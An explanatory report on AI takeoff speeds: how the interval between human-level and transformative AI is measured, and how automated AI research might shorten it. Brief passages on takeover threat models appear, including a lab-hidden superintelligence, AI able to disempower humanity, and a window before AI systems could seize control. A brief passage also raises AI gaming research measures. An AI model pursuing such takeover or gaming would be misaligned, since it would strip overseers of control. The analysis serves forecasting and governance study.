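# Staged AI takeoff: what a few years between human-level and transformative AI would mean for institutions

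## What the milestones are and how to measure the time between them

AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people at intellectual work to AI that far exceeds them or remakes society. Researchers disagree about whether it would take days, years or generations. Its length matters because that is how long legislatures, courts, armed forces and companies would have to notice the change and act on it. A takeoff of a few days would be over before most of them had met. If it took fifty years, they could probably manage with existing elections, budgets and lawsuits. A takeoff of a few years would be awkward because institutions would have time to act, but many of their usual procedures would take too long to finish before it ended.

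The *Takeoff speeds report*, which Tom Davidson wrote in 2023 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives further reasons to care about the length of a takeoff. Davidson argues that a shorter takeoff leaves less time between the first clear evidence of danger and the point at which a response comes too late. It also leaves less time for the technology to spread, which raises the chance that one company or country gains a decisive lead over the rest. Measuring a takeoff requires choosing a start and an end point, and writers on the subject have chosen quite different ones.

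### Human-level AI, superintelligence and transformative AI

Human-level AI is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as a human professional. Davidson counts as cognitive any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does. A plumber is doing cognitive work when inspecting a leak and deciding what to try next, but not when turning the wrench. One system, or many narrower systems working together, might meet the standard.

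Many writers call this level artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they disagree about how capable a system must be to qualify. The research group Convergence Analysis summarises a Google DeepMind scale on which "competent" AGI outperforms at least half of skilled adults, "expert" AGI at least 90% and "virtuoso" AGI at least 99%, with a superhuman level above that. Two people who agree on every fact about AI progress could therefore date the arrival of AGI, and with it the start of a takeoff, years apart.

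Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar definition in the late 1990s, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, and included general wisdom and social skills alongside scientific creativity. A machine that could replace every scientist but could not judge a negotiation would therefore not qualify.

In this report, transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. The term refers to effects that have actually occurred, regardless of what the AI is capable of. Some definitions in the literature instead count potential effects. Convergence Analysis quotes one from the research group Epoch, under which AI is transformative if wide deployment would bring about a change comparable to the industrial revolution, and another from Gruetzemacher and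 Whittlestone, which is based on the potential for broad and practically irreversible change. Under either definition, AI could count as transformative without being used. Convergence Analysis also warns that the date on which someone develops transformative AI is not the date on which it transforms society.

Human-level AI and superintelligence are ability milestones, and transformative AI is an impact milestone. Davidson makes the same distinction between "capabilities takeoff" and "impact takeoff". He points out that the world can change slowly after a sudden gain in ability if regulation and caution keep AI out of the economy and ease only over decades, but that it can change faster than ability grows if each generation of AI spreads faster than the one before. He thinks impact takeoff is probably more important and also harder to forecast, because more things influence it.

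### From Good's explosion to Bostrom's three speeds

The idea that machine intelligence might rapidly outgrow human intelligence goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that an "explosion" would follow once people could put a machine to work designing a better machine. He gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion.

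This argument does not imply any particular speed, since its premises hold whether a machine needs ten years or ten minutes to design its successor. Later writers disagreed about the speed, and about whether one system or many would drive the explosion. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), a catalogue of the competing usages, describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff" or "foom", in which a single system quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson rejected that picture and expected many projects to advance more or less together. People often call his view "slow", but Barnett notes that Hanson also argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months.

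Bostrom replaced much of this vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured takeoff by the time between roughly human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* (2014) sets out his three speeds: a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one. The categories were partly about institutions from the start. According to Barnett, Bostrom predicted that a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and let people test each more powerful system before building the next.

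"Staged takeoff" has no settled definition, and Barnett's catalogue of a dozen or so usages does not include it. Here it means a takeoff that passes through distinguishable milestones over a few years, rather than over days or many decades. That is the upper end of "moderate" on Bostrom's scale. It would count as "soft" under the *AI Takeoff* entry on the web forum LessWrong, which applies that label to self-improvement over years or decades. The milestones must be distinguishable because a legislature can attach a duty or a budget to one only if somebody can tell, at the time, that AI has passed it.

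### Clock time between levels of ability

Bostrom's own measure is the simplest. He counts the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. His end point is "strong superintelligence", which Barnett quotes him describing as a level of intelligence vastly greater than the combined intellect of contemporary humanity. Between the two, Bostrom places a "crossover", after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and then a level at which one system is as capable as the whole of civilisation.

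The result is in years, so a reader can compare it with a term of office or the time it takes to pass a statute. But neither date would be easy to observe, because there is no agreed test for human-level AI and abilities do not arrive together. In a proposal that Barnett includes, Tobias Baumann argued that AI will probably surpass people in some domains long before others. He preferred to track the share of the world's economic activity that autonomous AI systems account for, and he allowed for measuring time in "political time", adjusted for the rate of social change. That adjustment is useful for studying institutions, since three years of upheaval affect a parliament differently from three quiet years, but it also makes the measure harder to compute. Bostrom no longer relies on sharp boundaries either. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he declines to define AGI and superintelligence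 precisely and allows that there may be no specific moment at which anyone "launches" superintelligence.

### Christiano's output test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to use world economic output instead. By his test, takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one.

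If output doubles in *n* years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/*n*) each year. For a doubling in four years, that factor is 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, so output grows about 19% a year. A doubling in one year is growth of 100%. The table compares these thresholds with some historical doubling times, which Davidson calculated from a data set by the economic researcher David Roodman.

| Date or threshold | Time for world output to double | Equivalent annual growth |
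|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 539 years | 0.1% |
| 1820 | 223 years | 0.3% |
| 1870 | 83 years | 0.8% |
| 1913 | 33 years | 2.1% |
| 2019 | 19 years | 3.7% |
| Must precede a two-year doubling | 8 years | 9% |
| Two-year doubling | 2 years | 41% |
| Must precede a one-year doubling | 4 years | 19% |
| One-year doubling | 1 year | 100% |

The historical rows show that growth can accelerate a great deal without counting as fast. Davidson turns Christiano's test into a ratio, each doubling time divided by the next, and calls a ratio of four or more fast and a ratio of two or less slow. During the industrial revolution the ratios stayed between two and three, so even that period does not qualify as fast. AI Impacts, a research group that looks for historical precedents, searched for periods in which world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a span four times as long.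 It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Output figures for that long ago are reconstructions with wide errors, so these precedents show little more than that such breaks are rare.

Christiano's test has the major advantage of using numbers that statistical offices already publish, but it has two limits. It shows only whether a takeoff is slow, not how long it takes. The one-year doubling could come immediately after the four-year doubling or thirty years later, and the takeoff would count as "slow" in both cases. The test also gives no answer until one of the two doublings is complete, so it would never resolve if growth rose to 8% and stayed there. Barnett has a separate category, "no takeoff", for the belief that AI will not push growth to very high levels.

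Davidson also considers a version that does give a number of years, the time from the first year of 5% growth in the world economy to the first year of much faster growth. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the upper threshold at 20%, where he expects people to be struggling to keep up; his summary gives 30%. Recent growth has been about 3%, so he chose the lower threshold to signal that something unusual is going on. He excludes years in which the economy is recovering from a war or disaster. He says both thresholds are fairly arbitrary.

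### Davidson's 20% and 100%

Davidson's main measure is the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100% of them.

Davidson weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020, so the percentages are shares of pay, and a task that fills millions of working days counts for much more than a rare one. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the changes needed for automation and could make them within a year if they treated the job as a priority. "Automate" is stricter than "perform". If people write a billion emails a day, a single AI that writes excellent emails can perform the task, but AI can automate it only when there are enough chips to run AI that writes more than a billion equally good ones a day. "Could" means that the tasks need not have been automated yet. In *What a compute-centric framework says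 about AI takeoff speeds*, where Davidson presents his conclusions for a wider audience, he says that the measure concerns capabilities and not impact.

The count starts at 20% because one isolated success, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach a 5% threshold. Starting at 50% would be too late, since AI might already be having close to transformative effects. The world economy produces about $100 trillion a year and about half of that pays for labour, so AI able to take over a fifth of the work could add roughly $10 trillion a year if organisations used it wherever it was profitable.

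Of the three measures, this one comes closest to the question most people have in mind, which is how long we would have between AI that matters a great deal and AI that can do everything. It is also the only one that can't be read directly from data. Davidson concedes that his quantities mostly can't be measured straightforwardly, at least at present. The list of tasks also changes over time. In his example, most people in 1700 worked in agriculture, and machines may since have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did then, without bringing anyone near automating the rest. This is a reason to be cautious about the lower threshold, since a society could pass the 20% mark just as undramatically and still have decades of ordinary progress ahead.

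Davidson's interval ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, since AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a professional is human-level AI. Davidson's median estimate for the time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks is about three years, and he thinks going from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take less than another year. These periods are consecutive, so the total time from the 20% milestone to superintelligence is their sum. Davidson chose to focus on the earlier period because he thinks there is more disagreement about how long the world will live with AI that is below human level but already hugely consequential.

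### Why "slow" can be quick and smooth can be steep

If a one-year doubling immediately follows Christiano's four-year doubling, the takeoff is slow by definition, but world output still quadruples in five years, about one parliamentary term. At 3% growth, the same expansion takes about 47 years.

Some participants in the debate want to retire the term "slow takeoff" because it often misleads. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a 2024 post, argues that "slow" came to stand for a smooth path, and that policymakers will take it to mean they have more time. Its author weakly expects the smooth path to be faster, because people would use each improved AI to help build the next one, speeding up progress early. On an abrupt path, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. One commenter recalled telling people who found Christiano's scenario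 more sensible that Christiano himself had likened it to the industrial revolution made a hundred times faster, which would take a year and a half if the original took 150 years. Another thought Christiano had something longer in mind, perhaps five to ten years.

How smooth a takeoff is doesn't determine how long it lasts. Barnett uses Katja Grace's definition of a discontinuity, which is an advance that takes some measure of progress well above what past progress would have led people to expect. Its size is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that it is equivalent to. A trend with no discontinuities can still climb very steeply. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as AI able to do 20% of them. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.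 If it grows about threefold a year, crossing that gap takes eight years. At fivefold a year it takes a little under six, and at a hundredfold, which Davidson regards as possible once AI does much of the research, it takes two. Each of these is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so an agency that waited for a jump before acting would wait through the entire takeoff.

Gradual progress in AI can also look sudden in the output figures. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into the part that AI drives and the rest. While the AI part is small, it can grow very quickly and barely change total output. By the time its growth noticeably raises the total, AI may be about to dominate the economy, and output could double in a year with no four-year doubling beforehand.

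A commenter on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* used a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is AI output plus human output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, raising the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was close to nothing and the total was about one unit. The economy therefore doubled over those four years, with some help from ordinary growth in human output, and Christiano's condition holds. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the condition fails, because the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only half of human output, at a total of 1.5 units, and no four-year doubling has come before it. In this model, whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast depends on whether AI output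 grows by less or more than about threefold a year, so a modest error in that rate can change the classification.

### Hard cases

An AI might outdo the best mathematicians but be too unreliable to handle an ordinary office's correspondence, scheduling and accounts. Davidson gives reasons to expect this kind of unevenness. AI has an advantage where training data are plentiful and where checking an answer is easier than finding one, and mathematical proof fits the second description very well. Such an AI would be neither human-level nor superintelligent, because it would fail at a large part of what professionals do, so the interval Bostrom measures would not have begun. The mathematics alone would not start Davidson's interval either, because mathematicians earn a tiny share of the world's pay. World output might not change noticeably for years.

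None of the three measures would therefore register a situation that a science ministry or a signals intelligence agency would consider a very large event. This weakness comes from weighting tasks by wages, which gives little credit to work that few people do but much else depends on. AI research is the most important example, since AI that is good at it could speed up everything that comes after. Davidson partly corrects for this with a second count, from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research and development alone.

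Suppose that a company builds a superintelligence and never lets it out of the laboratory. The interval Bostrom measures has ended, but Christiano's test registers nothing and transformative AI has not arrived. Davidson's 100% milestone has passed if the company has enough chips for the AI to automate the world's work, even though no customer has ever used the system. With chips for only a few copies, the AI can perform every cognitive task but the milestone has not been reached. Economic statistics would not reveal any of this to outsiders. Davidson considers the general problem plausible because a laboratory might prefer to use its best AI for further research instead of selling access to it. He put the chance at about 15% that AI able to disempower humanity would exist before AI added $3 trillion a year to the world economy, but warned that this number was especially shaky.

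People can decide, to some extent, when such a system has its impact. Bostrom builds his 2026 models around this choice, with one date for reaching AGI and a later one for deploying it fully. For many settings of the models, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A forecaster who extrapolates the time between an ability milestone and an impact milestone from technical trends alone will therefore miss the effect of such decisions.

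The order of the milestones can also reverse. Convergence Analysis lists ways in which AI could transform society without reaching the higher grades of general intelligence. For instance, it could automate a large fraction of current tasks and cause mass unemployment, or narrow systems could transform energy production. If this happens in 2032 and human-level AI follows in 2035, the interval from human-level AI to transformative AI is minus three years. If both arrive in the same year, it is zero. A minister told to expect "a few years between human-level and transformative AI" would wrongly expect the disruption to come after human-level AI. The error would lie in the choice of milestones, because the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, or from 5% growth to 20%, could still be long.

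In the discussion under the 2024 post on terminology, several commenters wanted to drop the paired adjectives, name a start and an end, and give the unit, as in "years-long takeoff". One of them cared most about the time between when senior government officials realize what is coming and when a group of AI systems could take over the world if they tried. Almost by definition, government action on an unprecedented scale becomes possible in that window. Both ends are vague, as the commenter admitted, and they depend on who holds office and how well institutions could fight a rogue system, as well as on the technology. A government that pays attention sooner therefore lengthens the interval, even if AI develops the same way.

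## How AI that does AI research could shorten the interval

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors, and the more of it they take over, the sooner each new system could arrive. This is the main reason to expect a short interval, whether one counts from human-level AI to superintelligence or between Davidson's milestones of 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks. In his simulations for *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, automating research shortened the time between those milestones by a factor of about 2.5. At that ratio, a three-year interval would have lasted seven or eight years if people had done all the research themselves.

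The effect could be much larger if each improvement helps produce the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. In this report, an intelligence explosion means a version of this loop strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Most of the disagreement is about whether the loop would strengthen or weaken as it continued.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company has a model that can do useful AI research and a fixed stock of chips to run it on. Its engineers halve the computation the model needs to do the same work. The same chips can now run twice as many copies, so the company has twice as much AI research labour. The copies look for further improvements to the algorithms, training data and training methods. Some of the improvements they find reduce the computation needed again, others let the model do research tasks that only people could do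 before, and the next model starts with both.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reduces the process to two steps: AI expands the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds AI that expands it further. Similar loops have existed before, such as engineers using better chips to run better chip-design software.

Chips could be part of the AI loop too, but new factories take years to build. Most models therefore hold hardware fixed and are used to study whether software progress could keep accelerating on its own. Software's large contribution to AI progress so far makes this more plausible. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in Chinese, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that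 people often overestimate the figure.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates how quickly software improvements reduce the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. It places 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks, and finds that the computation needed fell about sixfold a year. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on how much a model gains from extra computation alone, which the researchers could measure in only three families of Llama models. Across the three, the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

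### How the pace depends on r

In the simplest version of the loop, AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Doubling cumulative research effort then makes software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, and about 1.6 times as efficient if *r* is 0.7.

To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. By then, though, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra labour gives the length of each doubling as a multiple of the last:

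2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8.1 | 10.9 | 14.6 | 19.7 | 59 months |

These figures are illustrative, because the six months is an assumption and nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency separate human-level AI from superintelligence. But the same 32-fold gain takes less than a year and a half in the top row and almost five years in the bottom row, although the first six months look identical.

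When r is above 1, progress speeds up by itself, and when r is below 1, it slows. But a takeoff could last only a few years even if r doesn't exceed 1, as long as progress starts fast enough. In the bottom row, for example, software becomes 32 times as efficient in about one parliamentary term.

Economists usually write the model in a slightly longer form, which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out. If A is the level of software technology and L is research labour, the rate of progress is

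δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work when they work in parallel. A larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. With a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A, so the rate of progress is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth is then faster than exponential whenever λ is greater than β, or equivalently whenever r = λ/β is greater than 1.

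The table assumes no duplication, so λ is 1. Duplication slows the acceleration but does not change the threshold. If λ is one half and r is still 2, the five doublings take 22 months instead of 17.

In the top row of the table, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 20 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Physical or practical limits would prevent it, and he thinks such an equation is useful if it describes a substantial part of the path before those limits are reached.

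### Published estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms, those rates are 0.92 and 0.86, so r is 1.07. Each doubling of research input then makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two needed to keep progress from slowing.

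Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates. The chess figure below comes from Erdil and colleagues, and the others come from Davidson and Houlden and from Ho and Whitfill. The last column applies each central estimate to the example in which the first doubling takes six months.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 41 months |
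| Tadepalli, mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 27 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 24 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 23 months |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 17 months |

Four of the five central values are above 1, and four of the five ranges include 1. The ranges matter more than the central values, because across Tadepalli's range alone, the time for five doublings runs from 15 months to more than 25 years. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the same spread around the threshold for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and attributes much of it to poor measures of research input and output.

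The measure of efficiency makes the most difference. Using the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found in Tadepalli's ratio would make r about 2.1. Tadepalli relies mainly on a different measure because Ho and colleagues measured the computation needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can use depends on the computation needed to run one. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome in Tadepalli's model, more than knowing everything else combined. AI companies are in a much better position than outsiders to measure that rate.

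### Whether AI can do the research, and whether the gains spread

The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on more than a favourable r. AI must become able to do most AI research, and the results must improve AI generally. Each round of progress must then enable the next, even though ideas get harder to find and few chips are added. Tasks that still need humans must not hold research back, and experiments must finish quickly enough to keep up. If any of these premises fails, AI may still speed up research considerably, but the acceleration won't sustain itself.

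In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defends the premise about ability by comparing AI research with mathematics. AI has advanced fastest where a machine can check the results, and he thinks AI research has many such checks. One is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Others are how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it can solve.

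Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that designing a measure an AI can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answers that pretraining progress consists of falling loss, and that real advances are harder to fake because they show up on many measures at once. His answer works better for pretraining than for the training that follows. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

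Wu also objected that much of the progress comes from better data, and Patel agrees that data matters a great deal. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of each year's best public model design and data set. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. But Patel says the data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text, which is ordinary machine-learning research that AI could take over. The largest models in the experiment used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, so the split may be different at the frontier.

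Patel thinks an AI trained to excel at AI research would produce more than better AI researchers, because learning algorithms tend to work well outside the field they were developed in. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also proved good at generating images. They first developed reasoning models on high-school mathematics and simple coding problems. He concedes that progress is uneven, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. Yet it is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and he expects automated research to produce a comparable advance in a single year.

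The history supports his view of the direction of the effect, but it is weaker evidence about the speed, because people spent years adapting those methods to new uses.

### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers can make each discovery only once, and they tend to make the easy ones first. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

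Estimates of r already account for this objection, because they measure how much efficiency improved while ideas were getting harder to find. An estimate above 1 means that extra labour more than made up for the difficulty. It is unclear whether past values of r would hold during an explosion, and there is a specific reason to expect them to fall.

Many algorithms help large models more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If companies discover it while their training runs are small and then scale up, the added chips increase its measured benefit. In an intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips, they would gain much less from the same discovery.

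Davidson thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably compare each new model with one from a few months earlier, when training runs were only somewhat smaller. In another invented example, the usual calculation gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold in a year, and the calculation with training compute held fixed gives 2.5-fold. That would lower r by about a quarter. This would change little for an estimate near 2, but it would lower Tadepalli's 1.07 to about 0.8, and progress would slow instead of accelerating. Davidson wants companies to publish the comparison, which needs only one extra calculation of how the new algorithms perform with the previous year's training compute.

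### Experiments need scarce chips

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training models. Research therefore needs compute for experiments as well as labour, and doubling the labour doesn't double the number of chips. The pace of algorithmic progress is commonly modelled as proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. With the same chips, doubling the labour then raises the pace by only 41%, and quadrupling it doubles the pace.

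In the worked example, this means that if r is 2 and only labour grows, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last, and five of them take 30 months instead of 17. Progress accelerates only if r is above 2. More efficient training partly offsets this, because each experiment needs less compute and the same chips can run more of them. How much this helps depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models, which is less likely for algorithms whose benefits grow with scale.

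METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at Anthropic had been improving about twice as fast as in the previous year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) works backwards from this finding, using the same square-root rule, to calculate how much AI must be adding to the company's research labour.

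Overall capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply all the additional growth, so they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

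She then squares that range, because labour is only one of the two inputs to algorithmic progress. Doubling overall progress therefore takes about four to nine times as much research labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so help that was enough at first is too little a few months later. She roughly estimates that the labour gain needed by November 2026 is tenfold.

Cotra uses a tenfold speedup to mean ten times as much *serial* labour, as if a researcher lived through ten days for every day that passes outside and did everything, including thinking and reading, ten times faster. This is more than a team of ten would provide, because ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold, which fits well with Cotra's figure, though people are not always good judges of their own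 productivity.

The result depends heavily on the square root, which gives labour an exponent of 0.5. With an exponent of 0.6, a threefold acceleration in algorithms would need about six times the labour, and with 0.4, nearly sixteen times. Cotra says substantially more or less than tenfold is plausible. The exponent matters less to the broader conclusion that AI has to speed up researchers far more than it speeds up AI progress.

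The square-root rule may also be too generous, since it implies that enough labour could always make up for missing chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, considers a formula in which it can't. In one version, with labour and compute weighted equally, ten times the labour makes the pace 2.8 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it 6 times as fast. However much labour a company adds, the pace never reaches 32 times the original. This limit is still high, since ten years of software progress would take less than four months at 32 times the usual pace. But ideas would also get harder to find at 32 times the usual rate.

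Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, are more sceptical. In their model, algorithms improve because companies invest in more compute, so algorithmic progress can't keep accelerating on its own if compute stops growing. That result follows from how they set up the model, so it doesn't by itself show that a software-only explosion is impossible. Past data can't easily settle the question because compute and algorithms have improved together for years.

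The stock of chips could also grow over several years. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two further feedbacks: advances in one field of research help others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. A shortage of chips might therefore make the takeoff last years instead of months.

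### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose that researchers spend half their time writing code and that AI makes coding eight times as fast. If all research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, work that used to take an hour now takes about 34 minutes, 4 for the code and 30 for the rest. Research is then about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would be only twice as fast.

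Research is probably more flexible than that. When code becomes easier to produce, people run more tests and try ideas they would once have had to think through first. If coding and other work can partly replace each other under the same square-root rule as before, eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

The example is based on Anthropic's report that its contributors each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. With fixed proportions, the amount of code could at most have doubled, so the figure is evidence against a strict bottleneck if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. It may well be worth less, because AI tends to write longer code for the same function and people now ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI's code is 1.8 times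 as long for the same purpose, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the gain in researcher output drops to 2.1.

Applying Cotra's calculation, 2.8 times the labour with the same experiment compute makes algorithms improve 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms supply between half and two thirds of the growth in capability, overall progress is then 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Producing eight times as much code therefore speeds up AI progress by less than 50%. Doubling the pace would take large gains in the rest of a researcher's work, such as choosing what to investigate and interpreting the results.

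Tadepalli models how the work left to humans limits research. If AI can do half of all research tasks and labour on them becomes practically free, research can reach at most twice what people would manage alone, assuming the tasks must be done in fixed proportions. If the proportions can vary as much as Tadepalli considers most likely, the limit is about six times. Once AI can do 90% of the tasks, these limits rise to ten times and roughly 370 times. The bottleneck therefore matters less as AI takes over more tasks, and the important question is how quickly it does so.

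To estimate that speed, Tadepalli uses the evaluator METR's measurements of the longest software and research tasks that AI can complete half the time. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person, and the length AI can handle has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From this and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. Less than half of the increase in task length came from improvements in AI software, but even counting only that part, automation advances more than three times as fast as an explosion requires.

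The calculation treats length as the only thing that makes a task hard. Deciding which of two projects to pursue may take an experienced researcher ten minutes and still be beyond an AI that can complete programming tasks that take a person a day. If a few tasks like that remained, they would hold back the rest of the research for longer than the trend in task length suggests.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion occurs only if AI takes over tasks quickly enough and r exceeds 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from a period when people did most of the research. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it covers only how far AI labour can replace human labour.

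### Investigation takes time

Some delays have nothing to do with how clever the researcher is. Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models an investigator choosing which hypothesis to test next. With probability *b*, which stands for intelligence, the investigator picks the best one available. Otherwise the choice is random, and a fraction *p* of random choices turn out to be useful. The chance that a test is useful is therefore

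b + (1 − b) × p

If one hypothesis in ten is useful, the chances for an investigator with b = 0.9 and another with b = 0.1 are 0.91 and 0.19, so the first makes progress 4.8 times as fast. The advantage grows as useful hypotheses become rarer, but it can never exceed nine times (0.9 divided by 0.1), however hard the problem is.

Each test also takes the same time no matter who chose it. In Luuk's simulations, even an investigator who always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a physical field, but 9.4 when each test took a hundredth of the time, as in a digital one.

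The limit follows partly from Luuk's definition of intelligence as only the ability to choose among tests. A better scientist might also design a shorter experiment, run many at once, or learn more from each result. Still, the argument seriously challenges claims that superintelligence would produce new drugs or materials within days. It applies less to AI research, most of which happens on computers, and Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields.

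AI that does AI research doesn't remove the interval, because training a large model takes time. Ord calls the time one generation of AI needs to produce the next the "generation time". If this time can't fall below some minimum, capability can't become infinite at a finite date, however much each generation improves on the last. Capability can still grow faster than exponentially, because each generation may bring a larger proportional gain than the one before.

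Different kinds of improvement have different generation times. A company can change the software around a model or fine-tune it without training a new one from scratch, but a better chip has to be made in a factory. If a full generation took at least three months, at most twelve would fit in three years. Whether takeoff was gradual or abrupt would depend on how much AI improved with each generation and how much of the gain companies could get from quicker changes between generations.

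## Evidence that AI progress is jumping or compounding

In 2026, AI passed several tests it had recently failed almost completely, and data from two leading companies suggested that progress was speeding up. People often cite both as signs that the interval between human-level and transformative AI will be short. However, the test results suggest a jump, which brings future progress forward once, while the company data suggest a higher rate of progress, which brings it forward a little more every month. Progress compounds only if the rate keeps rising.

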